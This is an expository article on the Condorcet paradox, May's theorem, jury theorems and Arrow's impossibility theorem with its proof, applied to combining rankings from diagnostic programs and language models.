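# Arrow's theorem, the Condorcet paradox and the limits of majority rule in combining recommendations

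## Majority rule and the Condorcet cycle

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' views into one decision. Two of its best-known results concern rankings. The Condorcet paradox, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785, is that a majority of a group can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, even though every member ranks the options consistently. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, extends the difficulty from majority voting to every method that uses only rankings. It shows that no such method can meet a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable on their own.

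Arrow's theorem and the Condorcet paradox both came out of the study of elections and committees, but neither proof depends on the rankings coming from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Arrow's theorem also applies to rankings of hypotheses by plausibility, and to one person's rankings of the same options by different criteria. The theorem applies to software as well, as when a hospital has to combine conflicting rankings from several diagnostic programs into a single answer, or a company has to do the same with several language models that were asked one question.

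An adviser is any person, program, model or criterion whose recommendation someone combines with others. Options are what advisers recommend or rank. A profile consists of one ranking from each adviser, and an aggregation rule turns any profile into one collective ranking or choice. Pairwise majority places X above Y when more advisers rank X above Y than the reverse. Plurality picks the option most often ranked first. Papers on language models often call plurality "majority voting", an unfortunate name because a plurality winner may have well under half of the votes.

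### Three programs and one patient

Suppose a hospital runs three diagnostic programs on one patient's file, and each ranks surgery (A), a drug (B) and waiting (C).

- Program 1: A > B > C
- Program 2: B > C > A
- Program 3: C > A > B

Plurality is no help here, since each treatment has one first place. So the doctor takes the treatments two at a time and counts.

| Comparison | In favour | Against | Majority result |
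|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Programs 1 and 3 | Program 2 | A above B |
| B over C | Programs 1 and 2 | Program 3 | B above C |
| C over A | Programs 2 and 3 | Program 1 | C above A |

Surgery beats the drug, the drug beats waiting, and waiting beats surgery, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle. A ranking is transitive when X above Y and Y above Z implies X above Z. The majority preference is not transitive, even though each program's ranking is. There is also no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by pairwise majority. Whichever option the doctor picks, two of the three programs rank some other option higher.

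This result is possible because a different pair of programs forms the majority in each row of the table. No program could belong to all three majorities, because a program that agreed with all three verdicts would have to rank the treatments in a circle.

A cycle does not require the symmetry of the example. Condorcet's own first case, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, had 60 voters and uneven margins. Of the 23 voters who put A first, all preferred B to C. Of the 19 who put B first, 17 preferred C to A. Of the 18 who put C first, 10 preferred A to B. Majorities therefore ranked A above B (33 voters), B above C (42) and C above A (35). Condorcet called such an outcome a contradictory system. With three options, the three pairwise majority verdicts can combine in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. With four options there are 64 possible combinations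 and only 24 rankings, and with five there are 1,024 and 120. These counts of logical possibilities do not show how often real advisers would produce a contradictory combination.

### Whoever sets the order decides

A doctor might skip the third comparison to save time. If the doctor compares surgery with the drug first, surgery wins but then loses to waiting. If the doctor compares the drug with waiting first, the drug wins but then loses to surgery. If the doctor compares surgery with waiting first, waiting wins but then loses to the drug. The programs, their rankings and the voting rule are the same in all three cases, but the option left out of the first comparison always wins. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons therefore decides the result, and can do so without altering or hiding any recommendation.

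This can happen unintentionally in software. A routine might go down a list of options, keeping the best so far and replacing it whenever a majority prefers the next one. It returns waiting on the list A, B, C and surgery on the list B, C, A. The output doesn't reveal the cycle, because the routine makes only two of the three comparisons. The obvious safeguard is to compare every pair, which takes little work on short lists, since n options need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3 for three options and 45 for ten.

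If there had been a Condorcet winner, the order would not have mattered, because an option that beats each of the others wins every comparison it enters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow eventually defended his demand for a transitive collective ranking by arguing that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path that leads to it. The economist Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. A procedure is path independent if choosing from smaller sets of options, and then choosing among the winners, gives the same result however the options are divided. Pairwise majority is not path independent on the hospital's profile.

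Political scientists call the power to set the order agenda control, and they disagree about how far it reaches. Ali et al. (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, recall Richard McKelvey's extreme answer from 1976 that, where policies can vary in many ways, an agenda setter can exploit majority cycles to reach any outcome by putting proposals in a suitable sequence. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, explain that if policies differ on at least two dimensions, there is almost always a majority cycle through any two of them. The agenda setter can lead voters around this cycle as long as they vote sincerely, choosing whichever of the two proposals before them they rank higher. But they expect plausible agendas to end somewhere in the centre of the range, and Barberà and Gerber (2017) also argue that the agenda setter's power has limits. Plott and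 Levine, in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, nevertheless reported experiments in which the agenda influenced a committee's choice, within a range of circumstances.

A legislator who sees where the agenda is heading can vote insincerely, rejecting a favourite in an early round to block something worse later. An advisory program that has already issued its ranking cannot do this, which removes one of the ordinary checks on whoever writes the comparison routine.

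### Why two options are safe

With two options none of this can arise. One comparison cannot form a circle, and pairwise majority and plurality come to the same thing. Majority rule also has an unusually strong argument on its side here. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

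- The rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes (universal domain).
- It makes no difference which adviser cast which vote (anonymity).
- If every adviser switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or ahead and some advisers move towards it while nobody else moves, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof uses May's set-up, as Hansen (2009) describes it in *Kenneth O. May*, in which each adviser backs A, backs B or is indifferent. Suppose that *a* advisers back A and a smaller number *b* back B. If *a* − *b* of A's supporters were indifferent instead, each side would have *b* advisers. If everyone then switched sides, the numbers would not change, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires it to reverse. Only a tie satisfies both conditions. When the indifferent *a* − *b* advisers go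 back to supporting A, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for A. Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore favour the larger side, as majority rule does.

May's theorem also helps identify which conditions the alternatives to majority rule violate. Giving advisers unequal weights violates anonymity. A rule that requires two thirds of the advisers for surgery and otherwise defaults to waiting violates neutrality, though this may be proper if surgery is the irreversible option, just as courts presume innocence. A rule that requires two thirds for either treatment and otherwise returns no decision violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote does not always break a deadlock.

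With three or more options, majority rule can produce a cycle. Each row of the hospital's table compares only two options, so May's theorem applies to it, but no ranking is consistent with all the rows. Pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that the collective result be an ordering.

Plurality avoids cycles because counting first places always ranks the options, perhaps with ties. But with three options, it can choose one that would lose to either of the others in a straight contest. Jean-Charles de Borda, a mathematician and colleague of Condorcet's at the Paris Academy of Sciences, gave an example in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir the Academy printed in 1784. Of 21 electors, 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first, so A wins. But the 13 who voted for B or C all placed A last, so A would lose to either rival by 13 votes to 8. Borda likened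 B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. He also showed that plurality is exact with two candidates but not with more.

### Condorcet's two results of 1785

Condorcet's book on majority decisions contains both a powerful argument for majority voting, the jury theorem, and the most famous difficulty with it. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every adviser has the same probability, above one half, of being right. It also assumes that the advisers err independently, so one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows (through odd numbers, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

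If three independent programs judge whether a patient has a certain infection, and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly one is wrong with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one that errs, and the two probabilities add to 0.784. With five such programs, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The gain depends on the programs' competence. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do even worse. The assumption of independence is at least as fragile, since programs that learned from the same records are likely to share mistakes.

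Condorcet's central idea was to treat a vote as evidence about a fact. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers a hundred voters who are each right 60% of the time and who split 55 to 45 in favour of a over b. That split is about 58 times more probable if a is the better choice than if b is. The same calculation applies to the three 70% programs. When they split two to one, the probability of that split, with that particular program dissenting, is 0.147 if the majority is right and 0.063 if it is wrong. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right with probability 0.7, no better than one program alone. The panel is more reliable than a single program only when all three agree, in which case they are right with probability of about 0.93.

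Unlike the jury theorem, the paradox does not assume that there is a correct answer or that advisers are competent and independent. It needs only three or more options and advisers whose rankings conflict in a particular way. The jury theorem can also show when a cycle is unlikely. Suppose there is one true ranking, and each adviser, independently of the others, is more likely than not to order any given pair correctly. With enough advisers, the majority verdicts on all the pairs are almost certainly right, and verdicts that agree with one true ranking cannot form a cycle. A panel of three is far too small to give that level of certainty.

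Borda proposed a different remedy from Condorcet's. Each voter would rank all the candidates, each place in a ranking would earn points, rising in equal steps from the bottom, and the candidate with the highest total would win. Totals can always be put in order, so cycles cannot occur. Barnett relates Condorcet's objection that Borda's method can pass over a candidate who beats every other by majority. Later writers turned this disagreement into a famous quarrel, but Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, searched the Academy's records and found no evidence of a scientific exchange between the two. Condorcet announced his book on 14 July 1784, and Borda read his memoir a week later, saying that he had presented the ideas in 1770, though no historian has found a trace of that earlier version.

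### Preferences and estimates

The meaning of a cycle depends on what the rankings represent. Young distinguishes two traditions. In the one that has dominated modern social choice theory, people disagree because they want different things, and the aim is a fair compromise. In Condorcet's older tradition, they disagree because some of them are mistaken, and the aim is to find the ranking most likely to be true. Computer scientists have also taken up Condorcet's view. *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes a model in which a correct outcome exists and each vote is a noisy perception of it.

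The hospital could be in either position. Suppose first that all three programs rank the treatments by the patient's chance of surviving five years. There is then a fact of the matter, and the cycle proves that at least one of the three majority verdicts is false. The doctor has reason to look for more evidence, consult further advisers, or check which program has the best record. Condorcet read his own cycles in this way, as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions, and his way out was to give up the verdict with the smallest majority. (In the three-program case all the majorities are equal, so even that gives the doctor nothing to go on.)

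Suppose instead that Program 1 ranks by survival, Program 2 by the patient's comfort over the coming months, and Program 3 by cost. Every ranking may be accurate. The cycle is then a conflict between aims, and further testing will not remove it. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, gives a similar example in its chapter on group decision making, in which a software agent must book one holiday for three people whose preferences form the same cycle. It suggests that telling them their preferences cannot be reconciled may be better than giving them a defective group ranking. That is sensible advice for the holiday, but following it in the survival case would discard evidence.

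May's anonymity condition is close to a requirement of fairness when the voters are people with equal claims, but it is hard to defend for programs of unequal accuracy, because it gives the worst program as much weight as the best. Plurality, however, looks better for combining estimates than for combining preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports a result of Christian List and Robert Goodin for questions with more than two answers: if independent advisers with identical probabilities are more likely to name the correct answer than any single wrong one, the plurality choice becomes almost certainly correct as the panel grows. The result applies, for example, to advisers who are right 40% of the time and pick each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. Borda's objection that plurality can elect the candidate most voters like least has much less force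 in that setting.

Jury theorems require a correct answer that exists independently of how the advisers deliberate and vote, so it helps to check whether the question has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difficulty in politics is often an ambiguous question, since voters may be choosing the president who would best serve the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. "Which treatment is best?" is similarly ambiguous. It mixes a forecast of survival with a judgment about how much discomfort an extra month of life is worth, and the programs may differ on both. The hospital would do better to ask for the forecasts separately and combine those as estimates. It would still have to weigh survival against discomfort, and a majority of forecasting programs has no special authority to settle that trade-off.

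## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, plurality can choose the option that most advisers rank last, and the Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that earlier writers studied the faults of particular rules, whereas Arrow listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. With three or more options, no rule based on rankings has them all.

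Arrow published the first version in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, with a proof for two people and three options. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* came out in 1951. He restated the conditions in its second edition, published in 1963, after Julian Blau found a mistake in them.

### The five conditions

An adviser's ranking may contain ties, but it must be transitive and complete. Complete means that for any two options, the ranking either places one above the other or ties them. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite panel of at least two advisers. Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

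- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Collective ranking: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every adviser ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every adviser orders X and Y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of X and Y is the same in both.
- No dictator: there is no adviser whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

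(With a panel of one the theorem would be trivial, since weak Pareto alone makes a lone adviser a dictator.)

Arrow argued for an unrestricted domain because whoever picks the rule does so before seeing the rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three diagnostic programs can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A hospital that knows nothing about its programs in advance needs a rule that can handle all of these profiles. Arrow accepted that the condition is stronger than necessary when some rankings are known to be impossible.

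Arrow's theorem requires a collective ranking partly for convenience. Arrow imagined a community that chooses repeatedly, sometimes with one of the options missing. If it has ranked them all once, it can take the highest one still available. Similarly, a doctor with a ranking of treatments could choose the next best one when the operating theatre is closed. Weaker versions of this requirement lead to rules that give some advisers a veto.

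Weak Pareto is hard to dispute. If all three programs rank surgery above waiting, there would need to be a very good reason to reverse that order in the collective ranking. Arrow thought one could reject the condition only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The ban on dictators has an equally clear purpose, because the rest of the panel can affect the collective ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

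Independence requires the rule to order surgery and the drug using only which programs put surgery higher, which put the drug higher and which tie them, regardless of where they rank waiting. Arrow defended this condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the votes are in. Suppose two voters rank X > Y > Z > W and a third ranks Z > W > X > Y, and a club awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. X wins with 10 points to Z's 8. Then Y dies. Every voter ranked Y below X, so removing Y ought to make no difference, but when the club rescores the remaining candidates with 3, 2 and 1 points, X and Z tie at 7.

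The example does not quite fit the condition, because it removes an option and leaves the voters' opinions alone, whereas independence compares two profiles over the same options. In 1963 Arrow added the argument that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this insufficient too, since the condition also covers available options. It cites Gerry Mackie's objection that in the American presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid using voters' rankings of Ralph Nader to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. "Irrelevant" therefore means only "not one of the two options under comparison". A more practical argument for the condition is that without it, an adviser can often change the order of two options by moving a third.

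None of the five conditions requires a rule to treat the programs equally (anonymity) or the options equally (neutrality), both of which May's theorem on two options assumed. Arrow's theorem therefore still applies to a rule that gives Program 1 three votes and the other programs two each, or one that requires a larger majority for surgery than for the drug, so unequal weights alone do not avoid the impossibility.

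### The proof

The proof assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. A group of advisers is decisive for X over Y if the collective ranking places X above Y whenever every member of the group does, however the other advisers order them. A group is decisive overall if this holds for every pair. By weak Pareto, the whole panel is decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups within the panel until only one adviser is left, who is the dictator. It uses two lemmas, called spreading and shrinking here.

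**Spreading.** Suppose that in some profile every member of a group G ranks X above Y, everyone outside G ranks Y above X, and the collective ranking places X above Y. Then G is decisive for every pair.

By independence, G wins X over Y in every profile with that split, wherever the advisers put the other options. Take a third option Z. Let the members of G rank X > Y > Z, and let everyone else put Y above both X and Z, ordering X and Z however they like. Any further options can go at the bottom. Then:

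1. The collective ranking places X above Y, because G wins on this split.
2. It places Y above Z, because every adviser does (weak Pareto).
3. It therefore places X above Z, by transitivity.

The advisers outside G could order X and Z in any way, so the result does not depend on how they did. It does not depend on the position of Y either, because independence makes the collective order of X and Z depend only on how the advisers order those two. So the collective ranking places X above Z in every profile where all of G does, which means G is decisive for X over Z.

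A similar argument replaces the upper option. Let the members of G rank Z > X > Y, and let everyone else put X below both Z and Y. Every adviser ranks Z above X, and G wins X over Y, so the collective ranking places Z above Y. Repeating these replacements reaches every pair, including the original one reversed. We can go from X over Y to X over Z, then to Y over Z, then to Y over X.

**Shrinking.** If a decisive group has two or more members, some smaller group inside it is also decisive.

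Split the decisive group G into two non-empty parts, G₁ and G₂, and give the advisers the three rankings from the hospital example.

| Advisers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A > B > C |
| G₂ | B > C > A |
| Everyone outside G, if anyone | C > A > B |

Every member of G ranks B above C, so the collective ranking does too. Because the collective ranking is complete, it must also order A and B somehow.

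- If it places B above A, then G₂ has won against everyone else, because only G₂ ranks B above A. By spreading, G₂ is decisive.
- If it places A above B or ties them, then A is above C by transitivity, because B is above C. Only G₁ ranks A above C, so G₁ has won against everyone else and is decisive.

In both cases a smaller group is decisive. Because the panel is finite, we can start with the whole panel and repeat the shrinking step until one adviser remains. That adviser is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

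Spreading needs a third option to put between X and Y, and shrinking needs three options to build its profile, so neither argument applies when there are only two. Majority rule among three programs works well in that case, with any two programs decisive and no single program decisive. With three options, applying the shrinking step to majority rule produces the hospital's cycle. Majority rule still has no dictator, but only because it can violate transitivity.

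Independence lets a group's victory in one profile count in every profile where each program ranks that pair the same way. Borda's rule violates independence. Suppose Programs 1 and 2 rank B > C > A and Program 3 ranks C > B > A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B beats C by 5 points to 4. In the hospital's profile, each program ranks B and C in the same order as before, but all three treatments get 3 points. Programs 1 and 2 won in the first profile because of where A stood, so their victory does not carry over to other profiles, and the proof cannot extend it to other pairs.

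Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shortens the proof by looking for one pivotal adviser instead of a shrinking group. His main lemma is that if every adviser puts B at the very top or very bottom, the collective ranking must do so too. Otherwise some A would be at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some C. Every adviser could then move C above A without changing any comparison with B. Transitivity would still keep A at least as high as C, while weak Pareto would require C above A. So if B starts at the bottom of every ranking and the advisers move it to the top one after another, one adviser's move must make B jump from the bottom to the top of the collective ranking. The proof then shows that this adviser is a dictator.

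### Arrow's first version and its correction

Arrow's own argument for two advisers, here called Program 1 and Program 2, shows the contradiction in a single small profile. If the collective ranking ever followed Program 1 on a pair that Program 2 ranked the other way, then a chain of steps much like spreading shows that it would follow Program 1 on every pair, making Program 1 a dictator. The same goes for Program 2. So whenever the two disagree about a pair, the collective ranking must tie it. Now let Program 1 rank A > B > C and Program 2 rank C > A > B. Both put A above B, so the collective ranking does too. They disagree about B and C, so these tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so these must tie as well, and no ranking can satisfy all of these requirements.

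In 1950, Arrow used two conditions where the theorem now uses weak Pareto. An option that rises in the advisers' rankings must not fall in the collective ranking, and the rule must not fix the order of any pair of options in advance. He also required less than an unrestricted domain, because he thought it was enough for advisers to be free to rank some three of the options in any way.

Arrow's mistake was to assume that free rankings of just three options were enough. Eichinger (2009), in a presentation also called *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, sets out the counterexample that Blau published in 1957. It has four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom Blau named Glutton. Everyone may rank a, b and c freely, but d must come first or last in each ranking. If Glutton puts d first, all the others put it last, and if he puts it last, they all put it first.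 The rule follows Glutton on the order of a, b and c, and follows the others on whether d comes first or last. It always returns a ranking and meets Arrow's original conditions. Glutton is not a dictator, because the others overrule him on d every time.

On this restricted domain, the proof above fails at the spreading step. Glutton and the others never agree about d, so weak Pareto never applies to a pair that includes it, and Glutton's power over a, b and c cannot spread to d. Blau repaired the theorem by admitting every profile. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but thought it less serious than it looked, and complained that Blau's revised theorem rested on far stronger assumptions. Murakami had a point, because the two versions coincide when there are exactly three options, and even in Blau's example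 Glutton dictates the order of the three options that everyone is free to rank.

### A cycle through all the options

The shrinking step uses Condorcet's profile, which suggests that Arrow's theorem is a more general form of the Condorcet paradox. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) make this precise in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They prove that if a rule can return any complete set of pairwise verdicts, transitive or not, and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, then some profile yields a cycle. D'Antoni had already proved this for rankings without ties, and they extend the result to rankings with ties.

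Their argument is easiest to follow when the rule never returns a tie and treats all pairs alike. Let W be a smallest winning group, meaning one that prevails against everyone else but could not with any member missing. W has at least two members, since a single adviser who could win alone would be a dictator, so it can be split into two groups, W₁ and W₂. Suppose W₁ ranks A > B > C, W₂ ranks C > A > B, and everyone else ranks B > C > A. All of W ranks A over B, so A beats B. Only W₂ ranks C over B, and W₂ cannot win alone, so B beats C. Only W₁ ranks A over C, and W₁ cannot win alone either, so C beats A. Under majority voting with three programs, any two programs form a smallest winning group, and this construction reproduces the hospital's profile.

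Livson and Prokopenko also show that, for any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than transitivity, some profile produces a cycle that includes every option, however many there are. A cycle among only some of the options can be harmless. If the hospital adds a fourth treatment, D, and all three programs put it first, the cycle among surgery, the drug and waiting remains, but nobody needs to resolve it because D beats all three. If D is instead a second drug, which every program ranks just below the first, the rankings become A > B > D > C, B > D > C > A and C > A > B > D. Majorities then place A above B, B above D, D above C and C above A, so the cycle includes all four treatments.

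Such a cycle excludes any global ranking information, as the authors claim, when every step is strict. But their definition also admits cycles in which some but not all steps are ties. For example, suppose a rule places X above Y only when all advisers do, and otherwise ties them. If two advisers rank the treatments A > B > C and C > A > B, the rule places A above B, ties B with C and ties C with A. This is a cycle in the authors' sense, and no treatment beats both of the others. But the doctor can at least discard B, because A beats it and nothing beats A or C.

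Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, instead classify this failure as a violation of unrestricted domain, because a rule that must return a ranking has nothing to return for such a profile. A programmer can choose which condition fails by having the routine either output the cycle, which violates transitivity, or stop with an error message, which violates unrestricted domain.

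### Which condition each rule breaks

In the table, each rule is used to rank all the options. When an adviser ranks some options equally, plurality and Borda's rule split the points among them.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Transitivity of the collective ranking |
| Plurality | Independence and weak Pareto |
| Borda's rule | Independence |
| A fixed chosen adviser | No dictator |
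| A fixed list that ignores the advisers | Weak Pareto |

Plurality does worst, because it breaks both independence and weak Pareto. In Borda's example of the 21 electors, A led B by 8 first places to 7. If the six supporters of C, who already ranked B above A, moved B into first place, B would have 13 first places and overtake A, although no elector had changed the order of A and B. This breaks independence. Plurality breaks weak Pareto if all three programs rank surgery above the drug and the drug above waiting. Neither the drug nor waiting has a first place, so plurality ties them, although every program ranks the drug higher. This does no harm if the hospital only wants a winner, because at least one adviser ranks the plurality winner first, so the advisers cannot all prefer some other option.

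The last row of the table describes a hospital that always ranks surgery first, then the drug, then waiting. It would never face a cycle or a dictator, and changes in the programs' rankings would not affect its ranking. Four of the five conditions thus each have a rule that violates only that condition. Pairwise majority meets those four on suitably restricted domains, so none of the five conditions is redundant.

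### Common misreadings

Arrow's theorem is about how a rule behaves across all profiles, so it does not imply that any given profile will cause trouble. Arrow wrote of majority voting that "the paradox need not occur". Suppose the programs are choosing a dose, and each has a favourite and likes other doses less the further they are from it on either side. Program 1 ranks high > medium > low, Program 2 ranks low > medium > high, and Program 3 ranks medium > high > low. The majority ranking is medium > high > low, with no circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a circle when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, which he called single-peaked. The median voter's favourite ranks first.

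The theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad. A rule breaks a condition if it fails in even one profile, so a single failure among the hospital's 2,197 profiles counts as much as a thousand. The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. A tie between two good treatments and the choice of a treatment that most programs rank last are very different outcomes for the patient. Comparing rules in these ways requires information about which profiles occur and how harmful mistakes are, which Arrow's conditions don't include.

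The word "dictator" suggests someone with power, but Arrow's definition requires only that an adviser's strict preferences always match the collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whichever member is nearest. A program in a group of three could do the same by copying one of the other two. Its preferences would then always have a majority, so under majority voting it would count as a dictator even though it contributes nothing. This can happen only because the copying rules out some profiles. On an unrestricted domain, a dictator also prevails when everyone else disagrees, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

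Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, take the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That conclusion also assumes that a popular will must satisfy all five conditions, and critics reject that assumption. Arrow's theorem does not address strategic voting, because it takes the rankings as given. The best-known result on misreporting rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, came in the 1970s.

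A rule that uses more information than rankings can avoid Arrow's impossibility. Suppose each program grades each treatment as excellent, good, fair or poor, and the hospital ranks treatments by their middle grade. Middle grades always form a ranking, perhaps with ties, and the order of surgery and the drug depends only on the grades for those two. With an odd number of advisers, at least three, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades need a shared meaning. If one program's "good" may be another's "fair", with no limit on how far their standards differ, a similar impossibility result holds. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical scores likewise help only if one adviser's scores are comparable with another's. Arrow had left such information out on purpose, but in a 2012 interview he agreed that his theorem does not cover voters who call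 options good or bad instead of only ranking them.

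## Whether Arrow's conditions fit algorithmic advisers

Arrow called his conditions value judgments that express "the doctrines of citizens' sovereignty and rationality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Diagnostic programs are not citizens, so a hospital that combines their recommendations does not owe them sovereignty. The theorem still applies to these programs, but it matters only if the hospital has a reason to want a rule that meets the conditions, and the reasons that persuade people about elections do not always apply to programs.

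Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn rankings of three or more options into one ranking. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment in which two language-model agents negotiated over hospital triage for three rounds. An aligned agent moderated a biased partner without fully converting it, and the paper connects such limits to Arrow's theorem. But two agents that argue and revise their answers are not obviously following the kind of rule the theorem covers, and partial persuasion hardly needs an impossibility theorem to explain it.

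### Options that lie on a line

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because the rule is chosen before the rankings are known, and the same reason applies to a hospital that combines rankings from several programs. A supplier may update one of the programs after the hospital has installed the combining routine, and tests on old cases cover only the profiles that have already occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sensitivity analysis needs a wide domain. To find out how much a result depends on one program, an engineer changes that program's ranking and runs the rule again, often on a profile that has never occurred with a real patient.

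However, the nature of the options sometimes rules out the troublesome profiles. The best-known case is the single-peaked profile, such as the earlier one about doses. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line, the same for every adviser, so that each adviser ranks any two options on the same side of their favourite (the peak) with the one nearer the peak higher. An adviser may rank two options on opposite sides of the peak either way.

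Black's result for an odd number of advisers has a short proof. Suppose there are 2k + 1 of them. List their peaks from left to right, and let M be the one in the middle. M beats every other option:

1. Take any option X to the right of M. At least k + 1 advisers have their peak at M or to the left of it.
2. For each of these advisers, M is either the peak itself or lies between the peak and X. Each of them therefore ranks M above X.
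3. Since k + 1 is more than half of 2k + 1, M beats X. The mirror image of the argument deals with options to the left of M.

M is therefore a Condorcet winner. If no adviser's ranking contains ties, the same argument gives the rest of the majority ranking. With M deleted, the advisers' rankings are still single-peaked on the same line, so one of the remaining options beats all the others and comes second. Repeating this step places every option in order, so the majority ranking cannot contain a cycle.

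With an even number of advisers, majority rule can give an intransitive result even when their rankings are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two advisers who rank C > A > B and B > C > A, which is single-peaked on the line B, C, A. Pairwise majority ties A with B and B with C, yet both advisers rank C above A, so the result is not transitive. Hervé Moulin introduced a remedy in 1980, a "phantom" voter whose ranking the designer fixes in advance. Suppose two programs recommend 20 mg and 40 mg of a drug, and the hospital adds a phantom with its peak at 10 mg. The median is then 20 mg, the lower of the two recommended doses.

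Numerical recommendations often have this structure. If a program recommends 30 mg as the best dose, and the harm grows with the size of the error in either direction, its ranking of the doses is single-peaked. The same applies to a vehicle's speed or a room's temperature. The hospital doesn't need to collect full rankings, because the programs' top choices alone determine the winner. If three programs recommend 20, 30 and 70 mg, the median, 30 mg, wins. The average is 40, and if a misplaced decimal point turned the 70 into 700, the average would rise to 250 while the median stayed at 30.

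Preferences over numerical options are not always single-peaked, however. Suppose three programs advise a vehicle on its speed at a changing traffic light, and recommend 0, 20 and 50 km/h. The first and third may agree that the vehicle should either stop or clear the junction, and that 20 km/h is the worst choice because it would leave the vehicle in the middle of the crossing traffic. The median recommendation is 20 km/h, which two of the three programs rank last.

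Different kinds of treatment have no obvious order along a line. With three options and no ties, a profile is single-peaked on some line exactly when at least one option is never ranked last, since that option can go in the middle. In the hospital's cycle, surgery, the drug and waiting each come last once, so the profile is not single-peaked on any line. The requirement is stricter with more options. Each ranking must put an option from one end of the line last, an option from one end of what remains next-to-last, and so on. For a given line, this allows only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five options, and 512 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten. Programs that all judge treatments by the same attribute might meet this requirement, but there is no reason to expect it of programs that weigh survival, comfort and cost differently.

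### Criteria in the place of voters

Philosophers of science have argued most thoroughly about whether the theorem applies to advisers that are not people. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists compare theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no unique algorithm combines these into a verdict. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and no way to choose between them, but if Arrow's conditions are reasonable here, the theorem implies that there are none.

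Okasha thought the conditions were reasonable. He saw no reason to restrict the domain by excluding any combination of rankings in advance, unless two criteria always trade off against each other, as they would if every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy. He also considered two ways to avoid the impossibility result. The first is to compare only two theories, where majority rule works. Many famous choices in science were of this kind, but climate scientists compare numerous models, and even a simple correlation between x and y has three candidate explanations (x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both). The second is to ask only for the best theory instead of a full ranking, but similar impossibility results apply if the choices have to be reasonably consistent from one list of theories to another. The same is true of treatments, so a hospital that needs only the best one does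 not avoid the problem just by giving up the full ranking.

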